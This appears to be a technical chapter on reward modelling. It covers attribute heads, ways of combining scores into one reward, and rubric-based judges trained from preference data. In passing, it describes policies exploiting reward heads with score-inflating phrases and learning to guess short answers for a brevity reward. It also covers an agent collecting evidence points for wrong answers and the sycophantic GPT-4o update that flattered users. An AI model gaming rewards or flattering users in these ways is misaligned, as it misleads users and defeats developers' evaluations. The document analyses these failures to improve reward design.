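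Training two tasks together can hurt performance even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports that a shared network predicted alloy properties less well than separate networks, although the cosine between the gradients for resistivity and hardness was −0.0002. The paper offers this slightly negative value as an explanation for the loss, but two random directions in a large network usually have a cosine close to zero, so the value is hard to distinguish from chance. The harm more likely built up over many steps as the tasks competed for the same features.

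Comparing joint training with the single-loss baselines used for tuning λ is a more reliable test, because it measures the harm directly. The results should be broken down by category, since an average can hide negative transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Mistral and UltraFeedback, joint training raised the attribute heads' average score on RewardBench but lowered their hard chat score from 65.1 to 61.0. The preference head improved overall but lost 0.8 points on safety.

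It also helps to count how many pairs changed in each direction. Suppose joint training corrects the model's ranking on 40 of 500 test pairs but makes it wrong on 25 others. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the net change of 15 pairs has a standard error of about √65, or 8, so the improvement could still be due to chance. The 25 pairs that became wrong are worth reading even if the overall gain is real.

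The pairs on which the preference and the scores disagree deserve the closest look. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred item had the lower score in 20.15% of the pairs in its training data for robot reward models, which a language model had labelled. Tied pairs count as having no conflict.

They removed these conflicts by editing the scores. Their method sorts the items in each group from worst to best according to the comparisons, then changes the scores as little as possible so that no item scores lower than one ranked below it. If four items in this order have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, 2.5, and rounds both up to 3. In the example that opened this section, A and B would also get 2.5 each before rounding, the same tie that λ = 0.5 produces.

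Editing removes all reversals from the training data by construction. The trained model's scores agreed with its own comparisons 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an earlier model, RoboReward-4B. RoboReward-4B learned only from scores, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of editing.

The method also assumes that the comparisons are right. Wang, Zhan and colleagues chose to edit the scores because, in their tests, comparisons matched human experts better than scores did. Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest trusting the scores instead when a language model makes the comparisons and one response is more assertive or flattering.

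To find out which label to trust, a developer can set aside a few hundred conflicting pairs and ask new labellers to judge them, giving them more time and asking them to write down their reasons. If the new labellers don't consistently side with either label, the conflict is mostly noise, and the developer can drop those pairs. If they cite something that no attribute covers, such as formatting, both labels may be correct, and changing either one would lose information.

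The trained heads' predictions on the same pairs provide a further check. If the preference head matches the comparisons and the attribute heads match the ratings, the backbone has learned features that distinguish the two. If both kinds of head match the same label, training on the other kind has had little effect on these pairs, and changing λ or training separate models may help.

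## Turning attribute scores into a single reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a ranking of responses, the first to choose one and the second to make some more likely than others. A list of attribute scores doesn't always provide that ranking. Suppose a reward model scores two responses for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. Response A gets (3.0, 3.5, 1.0) and response B gets (3.6, 2.8, 3.0). If all three weights are 1, B scores higher, with 9.4 to A's 7.5. If the weights are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, A scores higher, with 3.10 to B's 2.52. The attribute scores are the same in both cases, so which response the policy learns to favor depends on the weights.

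NVIDIA's SteerLM method postpones this choice by training the policy to write responses with requested attribute scores, but someone still has to decide which scores to request. In their HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 for complexity and verbosity, which gave better answers than requesting 4 for everything. A weighted sum can't express a preference for the middle of a scale, because a nonzero weight on verbosity always favours either the wordier answer or the terser one, depending on its sign.

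### Fixed weights

Fixed weights assume that a point of correctness is worth the same on every prompt and at every level of quality. To train policies with HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used the reward

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

It chose these weights because they best separated the chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. Complexity and verbosity got no weight, so the formula doesn't penalize length. NVIDIA's later search for HelpSteer2-Preference included weights as low as −1, which allowed a length penalty.

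An attribute's influence on the total depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.65 for coherence. An increase of one standard deviation therefore adds 0.83 to the total for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and 0.29 for coherence. Because the helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide, the formula is close to 1.45 × correctness plus a small contribution from coherence.

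For PPO, NVIDIA then subtracted the average reward of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. This doesn't change the order of responses, but it sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Weights fitted to comparisons

A developer with comparison data can estimate the weights using the logistic regression suggested earlier for a pilot study, without the length term. For A and B, the differences in attribute scores are (−0.6, 0.7, −2.0). Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2 give a total of 0.58, so the model predicts that σ(0.58), or 64%, of labellers would prefer A. This bases the trade-off on the labellers' choices rather than the developer's opinion, but it still assumes that one trade-off suits every prompt.

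Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to yes/no checklists for generated images and videos in *VisionReward*. They trained a vision-language model to answer about 60 questions, many of them in graded series such as "Is the image very clear?", "Is the image clear?" and "Does the image avoid being blurry?". Each "yes" adds that question's weight to the reward. They fitted the weights to 44,000 comparisons of images and 1,795 comparisons of videos. Fitting a few dozen weights takes little data. On one image benchmark, accuracy was 77.6% with 200 comparisons and 81.3% with 4,000, and it did not improve further with 8,000.

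This simple sum correctly predicted people's choices 72.1% of the time on six-second videos, compared with 62.5% for the best of the other reward models. On the image benchmark HPDv2, it scored 81.7%, slightly below a specialized model's 83.5%.

The fitted weights also show roughly what drives the reward. For images, the question about matching the prompt has a weight of 2.354, more than all the other questions combined (about 2.24). The weights of the four image safety questions total 0.027, less than the weight for bright colours.

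All four video safety questions have a weight of exactly zero and a listed correlation of zero with people's preferences. Probably almost every video in the comparisons was safe, so the answers hardly varied. Logistic regression can only learn the value of qualities that differ within pairs. If a policy later produces unsafe videos, this reward won't penalize them. A developer should therefore set the weight of a rare but serious fault by hand, or add comparisons in which only one response has the fault.

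Correlated questions can also distort the weights. Xu and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" should be good, yet ordinary regression gave some questions negative weights. This can happen when two questions largely repeat each other, because a weight that is too high on one can offset a weight that is too low on the other. Xu and colleagues reset negative weights to zero after each pass through the data, which reduced accuracy only slightly. But a positive weight can be misleading too. "Is the camera motion highly dynamic?" has a weight of 0.112, although videos with highly dynamic camera motion were slightly less popular.

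### ArmoRM and prompt-dependent weights

Safety should count for more on a question about explosives than on a maths problem. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore chooses new weights for each prompt. It uses comparisons twice, with ratings in between:

1. The backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that several of the same researchers had trained on comparisons for an earlier paper. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze it.
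2. They fitted 19 linear attribute heads to ratings from eight datasets by least squares. With the backbone frozen, they could save its features once and fit the heads on an ordinary CPU.
3. They froze the heads as well and trained a gating network on comparisons. This small network reads the backbone's features for the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

The datasets used different scales, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted every rating to a range of 0 to 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so the regression loss skipped the missing ones. The team kept similar attributes separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and helpfulness in UltraFeedback, because people rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second, under different guidelines.

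The gating network sees only the prompt, so a response can't change its own weights. To train it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaling factor β:

−log σ(β(R_c − R_r)),

where R_c and R_r are the combined rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The factor is necessary because a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 produces small gaps. A gap of 0.02 gives a preference probability of only 0.505 when β is 1, but 0.88 when β is 100, the value at which training began.

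The comparisons partly repeated information from the attribute ratings. Of about a million pairs, at least 377,000 came from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where the order of the two responses comes from ratings. Many of those ratings had already been used to train the attribute heads.

#### The correction for verbosity

Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. Weights that can't be negative would pass this bias on to the reward, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues first adjusted each score r_i:

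r_i′ = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity.

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score had no Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, λ_i would be the slope of a regression of attribute i on verbosity.

The correction acts as a negative weight on verbosity. Suppose the gating network gives helpfulness 0.4 and correctness 0.6, and λ is 0.2 for both. The reward is then

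0.4(helpfulness − 0.2 × verbosity) + 0.6(correctness − 0.2 × verbosity) = 0.4 × helpfulness + 0.6 × correctness − 0.2 × verbosity,

which has the same weights that favoured response A. The paper's diagram of ArmoRM also shows −0.2 for verbosity, next to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correctness. Those numbers must be illustrative, because the gating network's weights can't add up to more than 1.

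Each λ_i is the same for every prompt. If someone asks for a detailed explanation, the correction still subtracts points for verbosity, and the gating network can reduce the penalty only by favouring attributes with a small λ. Some of the correlation with verbosity may also have been legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete. The correction removes an average correlation on UltraFeedback, so it may be too weak or too strong for a policy that has learned a different style.

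#### Results and the fixed-weight test

In the published version of the paper, Wang, Xiong and colleagues compare the gating network with a single set of 19 weights that they fitted to comparisons in the same way. The first column below is for the reward model that supplied the backbone.

| RewardBench section | Backbone's original reward | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
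| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |

(Leaving out the older test sets raises ArmoRM's overall score to 90.8, the figure in other comparisons.)

Fixed weights added only 1.3 points to the original model, and the gating network added another 4.1, mostly on hard chat and reasoning. Prompt-dependent weights clearly helped on this benchmark, but it is less clear that the attributes did, because the gating network added about 6 million parameters and trained on about a million pairs. To isolate the value of the ratings, Wang, Xiong and colleagues would have needed to train an ordinary preference head on the same pairs, with a similar number of extra parameters.

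Prompt-dependent weights also make rewards harder to compare across prompts. Suppose the answers to two different prompts both score 0.9 for coherence and 0.4 for complexity. If the gating network assigns weights of 0.8 to coherence and 0.2 to complexity on the first prompt, that answer's reward is 0.80. If it reverses the weights on the second, the reward is 0.50. The Bradley–Terry loss can't correct this, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt. The gating network partly undoes the ratings' fixed scale, so any threshold should again be applied to the attribute scores.

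*reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, points out that for the same reason no single direction in the backbone's features represents ArmoRM's reward. A developer can still read the 19 weights for any one prompt, but those weights explain the reward only if the heads measure what their names suggest.

### ENCORE and the entropy of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights without fitting anything to comparisons. They had Llama-3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as whether a response avoids stereotypes. For each rule they then calculated the entropy of its ratings,

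H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …),

where p_j is the share of responses that received rating j. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing, so each rule should get a weight proportional to

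e^(−H/τ), with τ = 2 by default.

The effect is moderate. A rule that always gave the same rating would have about 2.2 times the weight of one that used five grades equally often.

With a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, this method scored 88.5 on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's. About three quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other task changed by more than 2 points. With a different backbone, the score rose from 77.7 to 83.1.

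The argument from entropy to reliability doesn't hold in general. The table below applies the formula to four hypothetical yes/no rules, in a dataset where each pair has one good and one bad response.

| Rule's answers | Entropy | Weight before normalizing | Value for choosing between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 1.00 | None |
| "Yes" 99% of the time, at random | 0.06 | 0.97 | None |
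| "Yes" half the time, at random | 0.69 | 0.71 | None |
| "Yes" for every good response, "no" for every bad one | 0.69 | 0.71 | Perfect |

A rule that gives every response the same rating gets the highest weight. This does little harm by itself, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the responses. More seriously, a perfect rule gets the same weight as a coin toss, because entropy measures how much the ratings vary, not whether the variation is related to quality.

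The paper's theorem has the same gap. It correctly shows that Bradley–Terry training gives almost no weight to a rule whose scores don't favour the better response, but the paper calls such a rule "maximally entropic". The always-"yes" rule doesn't favour the better response either, and its entropy is zero. VisionReward's video safety questions are probably a real example. Fitting to comparisons gave them no weight, while ENCORE's formula would give them close to the maximum.

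The strong correlations may still be real for these ten rules. GPT-4 helped choose them from a list of 100, they all concern safety, and one model rated them all. Perhaps the low-entropy rules described blatant violations that the model could recognize reliably, while the others were vaguer. There is little reason to expect the same pattern for helpfulness or verbosity, where good ratings should vary widely. A developer with a few hundred comparisons can skip entropy and measure how often each rule favours the preferred response, counting ties as half.

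### Clipping, minimums and thresholds

A policy can exploit a weighted sum even when the weights are well chosen, because a regression head can predict values outside its rating scale. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that makes the helpfulness head predict 7 on a scale that ends at 4. Response C uses the phrase and scores (7, 1, 1). With weights of 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, its reward is 3.2, which beats A's 3.1 even though C's correctness score is only 1. Clipping the helpfulness score at 4 cuts C's reward to 2.0.

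Scores also need clipping at the bottom of the scale. With a weight of −0.2, a verbosity prediction of −5 would add 1 point to the reward. But clipping can't correct errors within the scale. If the helpfulness head wrongly predicts 4 for a response with a correctness of 3 and a verbosity of 1, that response still scores 3.2.

Summing attribute scores lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes two resulting problems: several slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, and the policy keeps earning reward for improving attributes that are already good enough. It proposes transforming each score around a minimum acceptable level before summing the scores.

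*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* uses a transformation of this kind, adding terms of the form log σ(score − reference). Each term can rise only to zero but can fall without limit, so a very high score adds little and a very low one lowers the total a lot. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total resembles a logical "and", in which the response has to be good on every attribute.

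The table applies several rules to the three responses. The minimum and the last two rules leave out verbosity, because a low verbosity score isn't a fault.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 7.5 | 9.4 | 9.0 | B |
| Weights 0.4, 0.6, −0.2 | 3.10 | 2.52 | 3.20 | C |
| The same, scores clipped to 0–4 | 3.10 | 2.52 | 2.00 | A |
| Lower of helpfulness and correctness | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | A |
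| Helpfulness, if correctness is at least 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | rejected | B |
| Sum of log σ(score − 2.5) | −0.79 | −0.84 | −1.71 | A |

Taking the minimum treats a response as only as good as its weakest attribute. This stops C without any clipping, but improving the other attributes doesn't raise the reward. The minimum is also sensitive to noise when there are many heads. If ten heads should all predict 3 but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest prediction will average about 2.2.

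A threshold suits requirements such as safety, where high scores on other attributes shouldn't make up for a failure. The exact cut-off matters, because raising the correctness threshold from 2.5 to 3 would reject B and make A the winner. Minimums and thresholds both need scores with a meaningful absolute level, which gives ratings an advantage over comparisons.

Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule for choosing training pairs, keeping a pair only if one image or video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. The rule kept 760,000 of about 1.76 million possible image pairs. But it works only for dimensions with a nonzero weight. All the video safety questions have a weight of zero, so every pair of videos ties on safety, and the rule can't reject a pair because its winner is unsafe.

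#### When one reward is easier to earn

A sum can also fail when every score is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for something easier, such as a short answer. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time if it writes out its reasoning, and never if it writes a short guess. If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, reasoning earns 0.6 points on average and guessing earns 1, so the policy learns to guess.

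Lowering the weight on brevity to 0.5 makes reasoning the better choice here, but the policy would still guess on any problem it solves less than half the time. This may be why Li, Woo and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. They recommend giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, so a wrong guess earns nothing. In one of their experiments, this rule preserved far more of the policy's accuracy than adding the rewards did.

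*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an AI agent, reports the same flaw. The agent's reward added points for correctness and for basing answers on retrieved evidence, then subtracted points for cost and repetition. The agent earned the evidence points even when its answer was wrong.

This approach needs one reward to take priority. Li, Woo and colleagues choose it automatically by briefly training the policy on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes the policy least, because an easily exploited reward can cause large changes. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. Helpfulness and safety may be harder to rank this way, since a policy that refuses every request is safe but useless. Errors in the head's predictions also affect any threshold on its scores, whereas Li, Woo and colleagues could check answers automatically.

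### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI encountered a related problem in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and sets their relative weights, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

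This can happen without any change to the original reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the thumbs-based score, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the primary reward alone, but if the developer adds the thumbs-based score with a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total.

OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or a test that isolates the new reward. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

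Thumbs ratings are absolute labels in the sense that each applies to a single response, but they are less specific than rubric labels. A rubric asks a particular question, such as whether the response contains a factual error, and labellers get instructions for answering it. A thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked the answer because it was correct, friendly or flattering. The episode is therefore weak evidence about rubrics, though it does provide good evidence that adding a useful signal can upset a working balance between reward signals.

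OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Before adding a reward, a developer could score existing response pairs with and without that reward and read the pairs where the winner changes. In this case, many of the new winners might have been flattering responses.

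## Using preferences to train judges that read written rubrics

Attribute heads score only a fixed list of qualities. A head for correctness doesn't measure whether a recipe leaves out nuts, as the user asked, and adding a head for nuts would mean collecting new ratings and training again. A rubric judge avoids this because it is a language model that takes the criterion as text, along with the prompt and response, and judges whether the response meets it. DeepMind's rule model for Sparrow already worked this way, but with the same 23 rules for every conversation. In newer systems, a second model, the rubric writer, produces a new list of criteria for each prompt.

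The usual total is a weighted average,

Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, for a child, in under 80 words:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 3 | Yes | No |
| Has fewer than 80 words | 2 | No | Yes |
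| Uses words a child would know | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

If A had also used a technical term, it would have lost the last point and tied with B at 0.50.

Labelling criteria by hand is expensive when every prompt has its own list, but large sets of pairwise comparisons already exist. Although a comparison doesn't show which criteria either response met, it can still train the whole system. The developer treats the rubric and the verdicts on each criterion as intermediate steps, and rewards the models when the final result matches the labeller's choice.

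### Training the writer and the judge in turn

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this with two copies of Qwen3-8B. In their system, Rubric-ARM, the writer sees only the prompt. The judge sees the prompt, the rubric and both responses, comments on each criterion and picks a winner, so there is no numerical total. Training has four steps:

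1. Both models first imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements.
2. The developer freezes the writer and trains the judge. The judge earns a point for picking the response that the labeller preferred, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion in the required format.
3. The developer freezes the judge and trains the writer. A rubric earns a point if the judge picks the preferred response when using it.
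4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on a new part of OpenRubrics, a public collection of comparisons with model-written rubrics.

Steps 2 and 3 use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If three of four rubrics lead the judge to the right answer, the writer learns to favour those three. If all four do, their rewards are equal, so the writer learns nothing from that pair.

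Training the judge before the writer gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 72.4% in the reverse order. Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this, that the writer's gradients are noisier than the judge's early in training. But the theorem's main assumption, about the relative size of the two gradients, is a rearrangement of its conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence for training the judge first.

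Rubric-ARM's 74.8% is an average over ten benchmarks, mostly for chat and following instructions. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics scored 58.9%, and Rubric-RM, which learned only by imitation, scored 70.1%. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 74.0%. Since Rubric-RM also uses rubrics, the gap between it and Rubric-ARM measures the value of reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics would be the natural control for measuring the value of the rubrics themselves.

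### Scoring one response at a time

A judge that needs two responses is awkward to use as a reward in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues used one by comparing each sampled response with a standard answer from the same policy, in both orders. The reward was 0, 0.5 or 1, so a response that narrowly beat the standard answer in both orders got the same reward as one that was far better.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) scores each response on its own with the weighted average above. To avoid ties, it replaces the judge's yes or no on each criterion with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". A criterion with a 93% probability of "true" counts as 0.86, and one with a 55% probability counts as 0.10.

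To train the judge from a comparison, the developer has it score each response several times and compares each score with the other response's average. Suppose the preferred response gets 0.7 and 0.2, an average of 0.45, and the other gets 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.30. The judge gets a point for the 0.7, which is above 0.30, but not for the 0.2. It also gets a point for the 0.1, which is below 0.45, but not for the 0.5. The judge therefore gets separate feedback on each evaluation, although the labeller only said which response was better.

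Averaging makes this feedback steadier. If the two responses' expected scores differ by Δ, and single evaluations vary around them with standard deviation σ, the chance that an evaluation earns its point is

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where n is the number of evaluations per response and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, this is 76% for n = 1 and 81% for n = 4.

During the writer's turn, the frozen judge scores both responses with each sampled rubric. The rubric earns a point if the preferred response gets the higher total, minus a penalty for long or repetitive lists. Without that penalty, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

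This reinforcement learning needs no criterion labels, but the warm-up before it does. For the warm-up, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade responses against rubrics, then kept only the pairs in which the preferred response got the higher total. The judge therefore learns what counts as meeting a criterion partly from machine-made absolute labels, filtered using the pairwise preferences.

Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1% on the same ten scores as Rubric-ARM, compared with 69.3% after the warm-up alone. The paper reports a gain of 3 points over "the strongest rubric baseline", Rubric-RM, but its table includes a stronger one, RIFL, at 71.7%. The paper also leaves out Rubric-ARM, which is 1.7 points ahead of Rubric-ARROW. Rubric-ARROW may be behind because it scores responses separately.

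The probability scores, which reflect the judge's confidence, help less than they seem to on InfoBench and hardly at all on IFBench, two tests of instruction following. With plain yes/no totals, 140 of 488 pairs tied on InfoBench and 115 of 444 tied on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with random probabilities, which also scrambled many rankings that had been correct. A fairer control would toss a coin only when the totals tie. Calculated that way from their figures, accuracy on InfoBench is 83.6% with probabilities and 78.3% with coin tosses, while on IFBench it is 70.9% and 70.4%.

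#### PaTaRM and a matched Bradley–Terry model

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) had already used nearly the same rule of checking each score against the other response's average. It combines general criteria for the type of task with specific criteria for each case. One model writes the specific criteria, assesses the response and gives a single score, balancing the criteria without explicit weights. The specific criteria can depend on the response as well as the prompt, so two answers to the same question may be judged by different criteria.

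A correct ranking receives a reward of 1.2 if the response's score differs from the other response's average score by up to 2, and 1.4 if it differs by more. When Jian and colleagues used a flat reward of 1.3 instead, the 8B model's accuracy collapsed late in training. They suggest this happened because the flat reward gave the model no incentive to keep a clear gap between the scores of good and bad responses.

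They also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the same comparisons, which came from a subset of Skywork's data:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley–Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley–Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

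Trained on the same preferences, the scalar model did better on RewardBench and the rubric judge, PaTaRM, did much better on RM-Bench, where a bad answer may be the more polished one. PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning, so the rubric may not fully explain its result. The choice of rubric seems to matter little here, since in a separate test general criteria alone gave 80.4%, specific criteria alone 81.2% and both together 81.4%.

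#### The missing zero point

These ranking rewards, like the Bradley–Terry loss, don't change when both responses' total scores shift by the same amount, so the absolute level of rubric scores has to come from the warm-up labels and the base model. Rubrics also vary in difficulty, and a mediocre answer can score 0.9 on an easy one. A developer who wants to set a score threshold should check it against criteria that people have labelled.

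In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score generated images, first on about 48,000 images with rubrics, verdicts and scores, then on about 4,000 preference pairs. They ran into a related problem when they used a Bradley–Terry-style reward in the second stage. Scores drifted to the two ends of the scale because a wider gap always increased the reward. They switched to a reward that stops growing once a score is far enough from the other image's average. This removes the incentive to push scores to the extremes, but it would still not penalize shifting both images' scores together.

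### Rubrics written with both responses in view

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this on 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench. A judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a random one written by the same base model. With rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, accuracy rose to 74.7%, and with poorly rated ones it fell to 49.3%. Part of this spread is circular, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one.

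C2, published in April, uses comparisons to produce examples of both kinds. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The developer then computes the judge's margin,

m = log P(preferred response) − log P(other response),

without a rubric and again with each one. A helpful rubric must make the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric. A misleading one must make it negative and smaller. If the margin starts at 0.4, a rubric that raises it to 1.5 is helpful and one that lowers it to −0.9 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.2 is neither, since the judge is still right but less confident. C2 keeps the strongest example of each kind.

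The rubric writer learns from these examples through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the helpful rubric more likely relative to the misleading one. The judge learns through GRPO to pick the preferred response and to classify the rubric as helpful or misleading. After training, if the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, the system judges the responses again without it.

C2 was trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, so its "binary preferences" began as GPT-4's ratings. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks. A judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics averaged 74.7%, or 75.6% when given rubrics from an untrained generator. This comparison, which Rubric-ARM lacked, suggests that good rubrics add about 4 points. Some of the gain may have come from repetition, because C2 saw each pair up to three times in training, once without a rubric and twice with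 one. Extra computation at test time doesn't explain the gain. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the judge without rubrics, but it stayed about 2 points ahead on RewardBench when that judge took a majority vote with the same budget.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics by contrasting the two responses in a preference pair. A large teacher model first analyses each response, quoting passages as evidence. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference, and the developer keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the response the labeller preferred. Rubrics from an 8B writer trained on 3,000 such examples raised an untrained Qwen3-8B judge's average score on three benchmarks from 76.4% to 85.8%. When the writer was trained on rubrics that the teacher produced in one step, without the analysis, the judge's score rose only to 79.0%.

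The RM-Bench scores of these systems aren't directly comparable, even though all three use Qwen3-8B, because the papers report different scores for the untrained model. They presumably prompted and tested it differently. Training raised the score from 71.0 to 78.7 for PaTaRM (a gain of 7.7 points), from 74.7 to 86.1 for CDRRM (11.4 points), and from 80.1 to 87.8 for C2 (7.7 points).

C2 and CDRRM also have an advantage over Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW because their rubric writers see both responses. In one of CDRRM's examples, a user wants an executive summary and one answer breaks off partway through a sentence. The rubric then requires a summary that isn't "cut off mid-sentence". This criterion is fair, but a writer would be unlikely to think of it without seeing the fault. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the writer judging the pair itself and putting its verdict into the rubric.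 Such rubrics are also harder to reuse, since each new pair gets its own list. A developer could test whether a rubric is reusable by applying it to new responses to the same prompt.

### Starting from labelled criteria

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA took their criteria from people's written comments. They started with 40,821 prompts from HelpSteer3, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. A language model turned the comments into principles with a yes or no answer, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the words that supported each one. The team removed principles with unsupported quotes and those that a response only partly met. They then kept a principle only if the other labellers' comments on the same response contained a similar one. This left about 100,000 of 1.2 million principles, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three volunteers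 checked 126 of these principles against the comments, and the majority agreed with the extracted answer in 88.9% of cases.

NVIDIA then trained a 70B Llama model to answer yes or no to a principle, with log P(yes) − log P(no) as the reward. It compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between similar responses:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
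| Yes/no, principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Yes/no, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |

The middle row makes the method look better than it is, because NVIDIA chose the principle that best described each part of the benchmark. With one principle throughout, the lead is 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench, which is small enough that a 2-point lead could be chance. Even so, the absolute labels did at least as well as the comparisons.

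The results on NVIDIA's own PrincipleBench give less support for judging criteria separately. For each of its 487 items, the model must pick which of two responses meets a stated principle, such as avoiding repetition. The yes/no model was right 91.6% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model, which isn't given the principle, was right 89.5% of the time. In most of these pairs, the response that met the principle must also have been the better one overall, so an overall score could replace a score on almost any single criterion. This resembles the overlap between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

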